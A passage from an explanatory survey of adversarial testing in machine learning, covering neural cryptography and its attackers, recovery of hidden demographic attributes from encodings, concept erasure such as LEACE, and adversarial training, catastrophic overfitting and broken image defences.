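The networks did better on the first task, and the untrained rule did better on the second. The differences are small, but with millions of test cases they are far too large to be due to chance.

### Giving Eve part of the secret

Giving Eve some of the key or message makes it a stronger attacker, but also changes the score to expect from a secure cipher. With a one-time pad, an Eve given three of eight key bits can recover three message bits and must guess the other five, so it gets 2.5 wrong on average instead of 4. If Eve averages fewer errors than this, the cipher is leaking information.

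On the eight-bit cipher, such an Eve could do much better. The key bits $k_0$, $k_1$ and $k_2$ each mask two message bits, so an Eve that knows all three can recover six of the eight message bits and, on average, gets only one bit wrong. An Eve that instead knows the message bits $p_1$, $p_4$ and $p_5$ can calculate $p_3$, $p_7$ and $p_6$. The leak had no effect on the original Eve's loss, but using it lowers the loss of these Eves. They can therefore learn to use it, and training can push Alice and Bob to remove it.

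A designer could train Alice and Bob against three Eves at once. One might see only the ciphertext, another the ciphertext and part of the key, and the third the ciphertext and part of the message. Defeating all three would be better evidence than defeating the original Eve, because some ciphers that pass one test would fail another. But if the three share a design and training method, they also share its weaknesses, and all of them could fail to learn the XOR of 32 ciphertext bits.

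Their failure would not justify calling the result a one-time pad either. For short messages, the designer can test that claim directly. With 16-bit messages and keys, the designer can run Alice on all $2^{32}$ message-key pairs, the same computation that builds the attacker's table, and count how many keys lead from each message to each ciphertext. If, for each ciphertext, the count is the same for every message, the cipher is perfectly secret as long as each key encrypts only one message.

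### Neural key exchange

An earlier form of neural cryptography resisted the attacker its designers considered but fell to others. In January 2002 the physicists Ido Kanter, Wolfgang Kinzel and Eran Kanter proposed that two parties could agree on a secret key by letting their networks learn from each other. The networks receive the same public random inputs, announce one-bit outputs and adjust their weights until they are synchronized. An eavesdropper with the same kind of network failed to catch up, which the physicists took as evidence of security. Klimov, Mityagin and Shamir explained why it failed in *Analysis of Neural Cryptography*. In their version, the parties update their weights only when their announced outputs agree, and the eavesdropper cannot influence when that happens. If each party has two hidden units, and each unit agrees with its counterpart with probability $p$, the parties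 make matching updates with probability $p^2/(p^2+(1-p)^2)$, while the eavesdropper matches them with probability only $p$. At $p = 0.8$, these probabilities are 94% and 80%. They then broke the scheme in three ways. In the first attack, they bred a population of about 2,500 networks, keeping those that predicted the announced bits, and at least one synchronized in more than half of the tests. In the second, they ran 100 networks with a changed learning rule that corrected the hidden unit most likely to be wrong, and at least one succeeded in more than 90% of tests. The third tracked the probability of every possible value of each weight and worked in most cases. The first two attacks used networks with the same structure as the parties' own, so changing the method was enough to break the scheme.

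### Fooling every small network at once

All these attackers succeed where one trained network fails. Research on GANs goes further and describes distributions that no network below a certain size can recognize as fake. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, consider a generator that has simply memorized $m$ real samples and outputs them at random. They prove that no discriminator with $p$ adjustable weights can tell this generator from the real source by more than $\varepsilon$ once

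$$m \ge \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2 \log(L L_\phi\, p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\Delta$ bounds the scores, and $L$ and $L_\phi$ limit how sharply the scores can change. With these fixed, the required number of samples grows roughly as $p/\varepsilon^2$. This bound holds because, for any one discriminator, the average score over enough samples is close to the average over the whole source. A network with $p$ weights can behave in only a limited number of appreciably different ways, so with enough samples this is true for all discriminators of that size at once. Giving the discriminator more real data doesn't help, because it is limited by its size.

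The same argument yields a leaking cipher. Suppose Alice and Bob use a public list of $2^{32}$ random masks, each 64 bits long, and the key selects one. Anyone with the list can narrow an intercepted message from $2^{64}$ possibilities to at most $2^{32}$, so the cipher leaks at least 32 of 64 bits. For messages of this length, an Eve of Abadi and Andersen's design has about 8,000 weights. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $p/\varepsilon^2$ is about 80 million, and the list is more than 50 times longer. The theorem's constant is unspecified, so these figures are only a guide. But if the list is long enough, almost any choice of masks would keep every Eve of this size close to chance, however well it trained.

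Arora and colleagues also show why a win for the generator should not be surprising. They prove that a mixture of roughly $p\log(p/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ generators can approximately defeat every discriminator with $p$ weights, whatever the real distribution, provided each generator can concentrate its output near any single point. The discriminator then does about as well as it can by always outputting one half. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, in discussing this result, that the measured distance can be small either because the two distributions are close or because the discriminators are too weak to detect the difference.

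Alice's network is far too small to hold a list of $2^{32}$ masks, but it may not need one. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from a random one. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses generators in which each output bit depends on only a few seed bits, so a network with a small, fixed number of layers can compute them. Assuming such generators exist, as cryptographers widely believe, the paper proves that a small network can produce a distribution far from its target while fooling every discriminator of polynomial size, depth and steepness, including discriminators much larger and deeper than the generator.

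The output can be so far from random because a generator with a 100-bit seed can produce at most $2^{100}$ of the $2^{1000}$ strings of 1,000 bits. A typical random string differs from the nearest of these in about 300 places. A discriminator of exponential size could exploit such gaps, but one of polynomial size cannot. This holds even for the best possible discriminator of that size with unlimited data, so neither an undertrained discriminator nor a shortage of samples explains the failure. In an experiment with a well-known candidate generator, a discriminator trained by standard methods could not tell the output from uniform random values. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training may not have found the best discriminator, and their argument rests on the theorem.

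This is a problem for anyone who wants a faithful image generator, but it is useful in cryptography because it means that a cipher's masks do not have to be truly random. The masks must still withstand far more than one trained Eve.

Chen and colleagues add that even proving that a generator fools a limited class of networks is extremely difficult. For a generator that stretches its seed somewhat, an unconditional proof that it fools constant-depth discriminators only slightly larger than its output would imply breakthroughs in the theory of computation. A designer whose generator beat its discriminator in training therefore cannot expect to prove it secure just by restricting the claim to small networks.

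### Cryptography limits its attackers too

Standard definitions of security also exclude some attackers, usually those with unlimited computing power. A defender of the training game could argue that it does the same with a lower limit on computing power.

The class of all polynomial-time programs includes the Gaussian elimination that recovers $p_0$, the chi-squared test, the attacks on neural key exchange, and every retrained Eve. It also includes efficient attacks that nobody has invented yet, including any that AI systems working as cryptanalysts may find. A security claim about this whole class does not depend on guessing the attacker's method, whereas a claim about one network design can fail as soon as the attacker adds a layer or stops using gradient descent, which any attacker is free to do.

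Eve is limited by its particular size and layout, and by a training procedure that may not find the best weights even for a network of that size and layout. Being a neural network is not itself the problem, because large enough networks can imitate any efficient program on inputs of a given length. This is why the class in Chen and colleagues' theorem is so demanding.

Considering only polynomial-time attackers can also miss practical attacks. The table attack takes $2^{2N}$ encryptions, which is not polynomial in $N$, but an ordinary computer can carry it out at $N = 16$. Cryptographers therefore also choose keys long enough to make the known attacks impractical. Such a security claim still usually depends on an unproven assumption that some mathematical problem is hard, but people can study and attack that problem separately from any one cipher.

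### How researchers report a null result

Some recent papers do not present a failed neural attack as proof of security. Calderon and colleagues tested the encryption schemes inside ML-KEM and HQC, which NIST selected to withstand quantum computers. They trained four networks on 500,000 ciphertexts per class, tested them on another 100,000 per class, and repeated the experiment with three keys. Accuracy ranged from 49.92% to 50.08%. They describe this result as consistent with security but state that a failure to distinguish "does not constitute a proof".

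Calderon and colleagues also allow for the number of tests they ran. In an experiment on double encryption, one of 90 results had a p-value of 0.0045, meaning that guessing would produce a score at least that far from 50% only 0.45% of the time. Among 90 tests of secure ciphers, about one should have a p-value below 0.01 by chance, so they required a p-value below 0.01/90, or about 0.0001, before treating a result as evidence of a leak.

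Their figures also give a rough estimate of the smallest leak the tests could detect. Three runs with 200,000 test ciphertexts each give a standard error of about 0.065 percentage points. To pass the corrected threshold in the ML-KEM and HQC experiment, a network would have needed an accuracy of about 50.24%. At this sample size, the tests would probably have missed RC4's leak, which gave the networks an accuracy of at most 50.16%. The networks detected that leak only because the RC4 experiment used 5 million test ciphertexts per class and ten times as much training data. A null result is much more informative when reported with an estimate of the smallest leak the test could have found.

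In *Dense auto-hetero associative memories applied to noisy communication channels*, neither a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units nor a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, could tell ten masked words apart. The paper does not treat their failure as a formal proof of security, and the mask's design gives a specific reason for caution. The sender makes each mask by passing a fresh random vector through a matrix built from secret patterns and keeping only the signs. With 90 patterns of 500 values each, as in the paper's main simulations, a typical pair of mask positions should agree about 54% or 46% of the time instead of 50%, and the direction of that pair's bias should be the same for every mask.

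An attacker with the same access as the two programs could exploit this. For each word, it would measure which pairs of positions tend to agree in the ciphertexts. Because each word flips these tendencies in its own way, the attacker could then identify the word in a new ciphertext by scoring it on all 124,750 pairs. A rough calculation suggests that, if the sender adds little noise, several thousand examples of each word would be enough to tell the ten words apart almost every time. Testing this would require only a table of pair counts for each word, with no neural network.

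## Recovering personal attributes that training was meant to hide

Engineers use a similar game to keep personal attributes out of a model's decisions. An encoder network turns a text or image into a list of numbers, called an encoding, and a classifier uses the encoding for a task such as scoring credit applications. A co-trained adversary learns to predict an attribute such as gender or age from the same encoding, while the encoder learns to make the classifier more accurate and the adversary less accurate. The encoding may still contain the attribute even if the adversary ends training no more accurate than chance.

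This game has no key, so the task classifier and the attacker receive the same numbers. As with Alice and Bob, the training loss rewards the encoder equally for removing the attribute and for storing it in a form that the adversary fails to read.

*Learning to protect communications with adversarial neural cryptography* describes its method as following research on such "fair representations", but adds a key that lets an authorized reader recover the hidden part. In its experiment on hiding one of several correlated numbers, Alice published an estimate of another. Eve's error was at first 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of Blind Eve, which saw nothing Alice sent, but this advantage then fell to zero. Abadi and Andersen do not report retraining Eve for this experiment, although retrained Eves had exposed leaks in their ciphers.

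### Race, gender and age in tweets

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested the method on two sets of tweets. One had 166,000 training and 10,000 test tweets, labelled with the author's probable race. An earlier algorithm had inferred these labels from location and wording, so in practice they separate African-American English from Standard American English. The other had 160,000 training and 10,000 test tweets from 436 users. Annotators had determined each user's gender and age group (18–34, or 35 and over) from LinkedIn profiles.

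The tasks were not inherently related to these attributes. One was to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, and the other was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. Elazar and Goldberg first removed the emojis and mentions, and balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time on every task and attribute.

The encoder $h$ read each tweet $x$ word by word. The task classifier $c$ predicted the task label $y$, and the adversary $a$ predicted the attribute $z$. The adversary minimized its own loss, while the encoder and task classifier minimized

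$$L(c(h(x)), y) - \lambda\, L(a(h(x)), z)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the adversary's failure counts. All three networks trained at once, using a layer that passes the encoding to the adversary unchanged but reverses the sign of the gradient on its way back to the encoder.

After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the adversary's design on the same tweets. The table compares its accuracy with that of an attacker on an encoder trained without an adversary. The last column shows how much of the attacker's advantage over guessing remained with adversarial training.

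| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, adversary in training | Edge remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 41% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 61% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 84% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 78% |

The co-trained adversary's accuracy was within four points of 50% in every case. When predicting race in the emoji task, it reached 49.0%, while the attacker reached 56.0% on the same test tweets. Judging by the adversary's score for gender, training had removed nearly all the information about it, but the attacker's edge over chance had fallen by only about a sixth.

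A majority vote over 101 tweets by the same author would raise accuracy from 56% to about 89% if the errors were independent, but they are probably correlated.

Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the encoder and adversary had overfitted, hiding the attributes only in the tweets they trained on. They trained new attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Overfitting would have left the attackers' accuracy near 50%, but it was between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the attributes were leaking even from the data the adversary had trained on. On another 166,000 tweets not used in training, an attacker predicted race in the emoji task with 59.7% accuracy.

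Rare words may partly explain why the attributes could be recovered. Tweets that the attackers consistently classified correctly contained less frequent words than tweets on which the attackers disagreed. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that the encoder saw these words too rarely during training to learn to remove the information they carry.

### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by increasing its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, varying $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 5, and training the encoder against two, three or five adversaries with different random starting weights. The attacker kept its original size throughout. The ranges below cover the different settings of each method. An accuracy below 50% counts as the same distance above 50%, since an attacker can reverse its answers.

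| Adversary during training | Race (emoji task) | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| Standard | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Larger | 56.2–58.1% | 55.4–58.9% | 54.3–60.2% |
| Different weight | 56.8–60.2% | 54.9–57.8% | 53.2–58.5% |
| Two, three or five adversaries | 54.8–57.4% | 54.1–56.4% | 55.7–58.8% |

Some settings reduced the leak considerably, but none removed it, and no setting was best for all three attributes. Neither combining the methods nor periodically restarting the adversary from new random weights improved the results. More adversarial pressure also made training unstable. With ten adversaries, or with $\lambda = 5$ in the emoji task, the network could not learn its main task.

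The adversary's score was a poor guide to which setting leaked least. Of the 13 settings that learned the emoji task, the one whose adversary scored closest to chance, within about 0.1 points, leaked the most, and the attacker scored 60.2% on it. The setting that leaked least had five adversaries, which scored about two points from chance.

The problem was larger when the attribute and the task were related. Elazar and Goldberg made 80% of the tweets with one kind of emoji come from one racial group and 80% of the others come from the other group, then tested the attacker on balanced data. The attacker's accuracy was 60.6% with the standard adversary, 63.8% to 69.4% with larger adversaries, and 58.6% with five adversaries.

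### Logistic regression as the attacker

An attacker doesn't need to match the adversary's design. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding sex, tissue, measuring platform and source dataset. In each training step, the adversary got five updates and the encoder got two to counter it. The correlation between the adversary's predictions and the true attributes fell during training.

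Paul and colleagues then trained logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on the finished encodings. It recovered a considerable amount of information about the attributes compared with a baseline with shuffled labels. Giving the adversary more weight usually reduced how much it recovered, though not steadily.

The adversary had several layers and could have represented almost any rule that logistic regression found, so its size is unlikely to explain the result. Paul and colleagues point out that an encoder cannot fully discard attributes related to age without harming its predictions. This explains why information remained in the encoding, but not why the adversary could no longer recover it. The size of the gap between the adversary and logistic regression is uncertain because they measured the first by correlation and the second by accuracy.

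Other recent tests show that recovery also depends on which encoding is examined. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) studies the encodings that language models export when summarizing text, and reports an additional test on gender as recorded in health records. Training against a two-layer adversary made gender harder to read from the targeted encoding, which came from the last token (word or word fragment), but logistic regression still scored well above 50%. Gender remained almost perfectly readable from another exported encoding, which pooled information across tokens and which the adversary had not targeted.

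Methods without an adversary need the same check. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) tested one that takes a 512-value encoding of a face and replaces the 100 values most closely tied to an attribute. A newly trained logistic regression classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy on race, gender and age, which suggests that the information was spread over many more values.

Some researchers aim for a guarantee instead. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) defines an optimal adversary as the classifier whose predictions differ most between groups, but in practice approximates it using gradient methods. The guarantee therefore depends on how close training comes to the optimum, as in the cipher game.

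### Erasing an attribute for every linear classifier

For linear attackers, the optimum can be calculated without training. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear predictor that uses an encoding has a lower expected loss than the best constant answer, under any convex loss, if and only if every group has the same average encoding. Convex losses include the usual loss for logistic regression.

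One direction of the proof is short. A linear predictor computes $b + WX$ from the encoding $X$. For a convex loss, the average loss within a group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction, which is $b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z]$ for group $Z$. If the groups have equal averages, this prediction is the same for all of them, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(b + WX,\, Z)] \ge \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X],\, Z)]$$

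The right-hand side is the loss from always giving the same answer. The argument holds for every $b$ and $W$, so we don't need to train an attacker to find out whether it works.

Their method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal in three steps:

1. Rescale the encodings so that they vary equally in all directions.
2. Remove the part that correlates with the attribute, which is a single direction for an attribute with two values.
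3. Undo the rescaling.

LEACE edits encodings so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen attribute better than by guessing, and it changes them less in mean squared distance than any other linear edit that does this. Belrose and colleagues applied it to biographies encoded by BERT, a language model. Logistic regression could then predict a person's gender no better than by guessing, while its accuracy in predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. An earlier method, which treats the problem as an adversarial game, came close to these results but took about a hundred times longer.

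An encoding can meet the theorem's condition and still reveal the group. Suppose the encoding is a single number, which is always 0 for one group and equally often −1 or 1 for the other. Both groups average 0, so the theorem applies, but squaring the number identifies the group every time. Even a linear rule that picks the second group whenever the number is above ½ is right 75% of the time when the groups are of equal size. The theorem doesn't limit this accuracy because it covers only convex losses, and the share of correct answers is not one.

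He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured these limits on photographs of faces in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They used encodings from four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, where one attribute in each pair was the task and the other was the secret. They scored attacks by AUROC, the probability that an attacker ranks a random person with the secret attribute above a random person without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

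| Attacker after LEACE | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Faces used to fit LEACE | 0.500 |
| Linear | New faces | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network | New faces | 0.863–0.903 |

The 0.500 follows from the theorem and would appear no matter how much the encodings leaked to other attackers. On new faces the group averages are no longer exactly equal, so even linear attackers gain a little. The theorem does not cover the neural network, which recovered the attributes well.

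The information an attacker has besides the encodings can matter as much as its design. He and colleagues also studied chest X-rays, whose encodings were supposed to reveal whether a patient had a collapsed lung but not whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. After LEACE, an attacker with only the encodings scored 0.804 at predicting the tube. Predicting it from the diagnosis alone would have scored 0.886, because tubes are common among patients with a collapsed lung, so this comparison suggested no additional leak. But an attacker also given the diagnosis still scored 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis.

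He and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which the task label $W$ and the secret $Z$ are independent random bits and the encoding is $W \oplus Z$. The encoding alone reveals nothing about $Z$, but anyone who also knows $W$ can calculate $Z$. The encoding is a one-time pad with the task label as its key, and a recipient of the data may well have that label.

### Protection against one kernel

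In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to extend erasure to nonlinear attackers by using kernels, which are formulas for the similarity of two encodings. A kernel lets a linear method work as if the encoding also contained extra features, such as squares and products of its values. In the one-number example above, a kernel that supplies the square would let a linear classifier separate the groups.

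For each kernel, they trained an eraser against a classifier in the expanded space, then trained another network to produce ordinary encodings with the same information removed. The data were word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) labelled as male-biased or female-biased. Before erasure, classifiers using any of the kernels recovered the label with more than 99% accuracy.

| Kernel used for erasure | Attacker with the same kernel and settings | Attacker with a separately chosen polynomial kernel | Small neural network |
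|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 97% |
| Equal mix of kernels | 49% | 98% | 97% |

In the first row, both attackers in the kernel columns use a polynomial kernel and differ only in its settings, yet accuracy rises from 59% to 98%. Erasure with a mixture of kernels appeared perfect against an attacker using the same kind of mixture, but it was no better against the neural network. The neural network reached the same 97% accuracy after erasure with a linear kernel, so the more elaborate kernels gave no extra protection against it.

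Unlike LEACE, this method has no proof that the attacker it trains against must fail. Ravfogel and colleagues solved the game approximately with alternating updates, and the 75% in the Laplace row shows that the intended attacker could still recover some information. But incomplete training cannot explain the result with the equal mix, where the intended attacker was at chance and the neural network was almost always right. Different kernels, or different settings of one kernel, give the attacker different features, and removing the attribute from one set of features can leave it intact in another.

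Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can feasibly hide an attribute from all nonlinear attackers without damaging the rest of the encoding, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. They note that, in the worst case, the encoding could contain the attribute in encrypted form. Efficient attackers would then find nothing, and an engineer would have no practical way to find and erase the attribute, but anyone with the key could read it.

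## Adversarially trained classifiers and self-play agents

An attacker can also defeat a network by changing its input. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong, such as a photograph that still plainly shows a cat but is labelled a truck. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier trains on altered images that an attack generates during training. Whether the classifier then resists other attacks depends heavily on how strong the training attack was.

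### The worst change within a limit

Researchers make "slightly" precise by setting a limit, $\varepsilon$. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

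$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label, $\delta_i$ for the change to colour value $i$, and $L$ for the loss. The attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The designer looks for weights that keep the loss low under that change.

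The inner maximum corresponds to the best possible Eve in Abadi and Andersen's formulas, and designers have to approximate both. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each with up to 17 possible levels within the limit, so nobody can try every altered image.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) approximates the maximum in a single step. It finds which direction of change in each colour value would raise the loss, then moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and returning any value that has exceeded the limit to within it. It usually starts at a random point within the limit, and a thorough attacker repeats it from several such points.

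Both attacks use the classifier's current weights and start over on every image, so they don't lag behind the classifier as Eve lags behind Alice. But a single step can be such a poor search that the classifier learns to defeat it without becoming robust.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The single-step attack works well only if the loss keeps rising in the direction of the first gradient. Suppose that changing one colour value affects the loss as follows (the figures are invented):

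| Change | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The single-step attack starts at 0, where the loss is rising, and jumps to 8, where the loss is only 0.1. An attack with steps of 2 finds the peak at 4. A classifier trained on the single-step attack therefore gets the same low training loss whether its loss peaks at 4 or stays at 0.1 throughout.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named the resulting failure catastrophic overfitting. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on several versions of the single-step attack, then tested them with a PGD attack of 50 steps from ten random starting points:

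| Single-step attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from the original image, step of 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Starts from a random change, step of 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Starts from a random change, step of 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Starts from a random change, step of 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Wong and colleagues suggest that the two failed versions produced too narrow a range of examples. Nearly every colour value moved by the full 8 or not at all, so the classifier had almost no training on the changes in between.

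Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse in much finer detail by saving the weights every few dozen batches:

1. Over 200 to 300 batches, the direction of the training attack drifts away from the direction that a multi-step attack would take. Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, falls from 0.79 to 0.32.
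2. Accuracy under a ten-step attack then drops from 44% to 11% within 100 batches. Over the same interval, accuracy on unaltered images rises from 73% to 80%.
3. The training attack ends up having almost no effect, so the classifier is in practice training on unaltered images. Even a three-step attack misses the problem and reports an accuracy of 86%.

In a run that Pan measured only once per epoch, accuracy under the ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% between one measurement and the next.

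The training loss barely changes when robustness collapses. Pan evaluated models along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, while accuracy under the ten-step attack fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. The loss therefore gives training almost no signal to restore robustness.

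Testing on new images doesn't reveal the problem either. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that accuracy under the single-step attack jumps on both training and test images, because the classifier has overfitted to the attack, not the data. A designer who compared classifiers by their resistance to the training attack could therefore prefer the overfitted one.

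In the table from Wong and colleagues, training with a single-step attack from a random start also produced a classifier with real robustness, using a fraction of the usual computation. A weak attack can therefore be good enough for training and still be useless as a test. Pan's remedy relies on this distinction, training with a single-step attack but checking the classifier after every epoch with a ten-step attack. If accuracy has fallen too far, it resets the weights to their running average. None of Pan's runs with this safeguard collapsed, whereas half of the CIFAR-10 runs without it did.

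### Obscurity to an adversary

Catastrophic overfitting ends in gradient masking, a condition in which a classifier's gradients no longer help an attacker find adversarial examples, although the examples still exist. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave a name to the gap between what an attack finds and what is there to find. They define a model's obscurity to an adversary $f$ as

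$$\text{obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the average loss under the worst permitted changes and $\hat{L}(\theta, f)$ is the average loss under the changes that $f$ finds. Obscurity is never negative, because no attack can do more damage than the worst one. Nobody can usually compute $L(\theta)$, but any stronger attack gives a minimum for it, and so for the obscurity. The same subtraction works for ciphers. Retraining Eve showed that Abadi and Andersen's 14 working ciphers had an average obscurity to the co-trained Eve of at least 1.2 bits.

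Uesato and colleagues measured the gap for five image defences. Where a defence blocked or distorted gradients, they used an attack that doesn't need them. The attack shifts all the colour values in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, and estimates the slope from the difference between the classifier's outputs.

| Defence | Accuracy in a test like the original one | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
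|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression of the input | 15% | 0% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 75% | below 10% |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | about 1% |
| Cleaning the image with a denoising network | 75% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 47% | no lower |

The denoising network had won a competition in which it faced more than 100 attacks, but none of them was designed with knowledge of the defence, so their number added little evidence of security. Its 75% accuracy was measured on images made to fool the classifier without the denoiser. Uesato and colleagues treated the denoiser and the classifier as a single network and ran an ordinary gradient attack on it, which reduced accuracy to zero.

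### Two rounds of broken defences

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each was claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by a defence's design. Some contained a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and others chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded.

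Athalye and colleagues got around each obstacle by replacing the step that had no useful gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, averaging the gradient over many random draws, or restating the problem so that the long computation dropped out. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy when used alone. The two remaining defences both used adversarial training. The defence by Mądry and colleagues, which trained with multi-step attacks, kept 47% accuracy. The other, which trained its final model with single-step attacks for speed, kept 15%, even though its attacker was allowed changes only about half as large.

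Defence papers then began to include adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence using knowledge of how it works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no defence papers did this in 2017 and nearly all did by 2020. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen newer defences they examined, and found that most gave no extra robustness. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

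Tramèr and colleagues also looked at defences combined with adversarial training, and many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the added defence prevents the training attack from reliably finding adversarial examples, the classifier never learns to handle them.

Together, the two studies weakened or broke 20 of 22 published defences. The proportion may not hold for defences in general, since Tramèr and colleagues chose the ones they studied to illustrate different ideas. But all 22 had passed their designers' own tests, so passing those tests did little to separate sound defences from unsound ones.

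Researchers now compare image defences mainly on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In mid-2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 models on the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 list, the newest from 2024. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of these models, whose leaderboard accuracies under attack range from 43.21% for a classifier by Wong and colleagues to 70.69% for a 2023 model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that the 2023 model ranks fifth. It still misclassifies nearly three images in ten when an attacker stays within the limit on how much each image may be changed.

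Designers can adjust their defences until a fixed set of attacks fails, so the leaderboard's maintainers also accept results from adaptive attacks on individual models.

### Why multi-step training held up

Adversarial training with PGD has fared much better than most other defences. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on seven-step attacks and then tested it with stronger ones:

| Attack | Accuracy |
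|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Single step | 56.1% |
| Seven steps, as in training | 50.0% |
| Twenty steps | 45.8% |
| Thirty steps with a different loss | 46.8% |

The stronger attacks lowered accuracy by about four points, whereas the defences with masked gradients lost nearly all their accuracy. Later tests gave similar results. When Uesato and colleagues attacked their own version of this classifier without gradients, it kept 51% accuracy, and the new attack succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Even the single-step classifiers with a random start lost little. Wong and colleagues reported 46.06% accuracy for their best one, and RobustBench lists 43.21% for their method.

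PGD avoids several of the weaknesses that let a leaking cipher beat Eve, because it has full access to the weights and searches directly for the failure the designer is worried about. Researchers can partly measure how close the search comes to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, and no run did far more damage than the rest. From these experiments, the researchers conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would do much better. They compared these "first-order" attackers to the polynomial-time attackers of cryptography, though the first-order class is narrower.

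For small networks, the worst case can even be computed exactly. Wong and colleagues did so for networks that recognize handwritten digits, using a method from formal verification that accounts for every permitted change. On a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1, they had trained the networks with a limit of 0.3, but the exact calculation was feasible only for a limit of 0.1:

| Training attack | Accuracy under PGD | Exact worst-case accuracy |
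|---|---|---|
| Multi-step | 97.66% | 96.7% |
| Single-step with a random start | 97.53% | 96.8% |

PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for only about one image in a hundred. In this case, PGD's failure to find an adversarial example was good evidence that none existed, because the exact calculation had shown how rarely PGD missed one.

All these results apply within a stated limit. When Mądry and colleagues let the attacker make slightly larger changes than in training, accuracy on handwritten digits dropped sharply. Their digit classifier did withstand some changes measured by total size across the image instead of the largest change to any pixel. But Athalye and colleagues warn that training on one kind of change generally gives limited protection against others. A sticker on a road sign, for instance, changes a few pixels by far more than 8 levels and leaves the rest alone. *Laundering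 AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) repeats the warning and adds that adversarial training scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. With normal training, the CIFAR-10 classifier above would have scored 95.2% on unaltered images, about eight points more than it did with adversarial training.

### Self-play and a superhuman Go program

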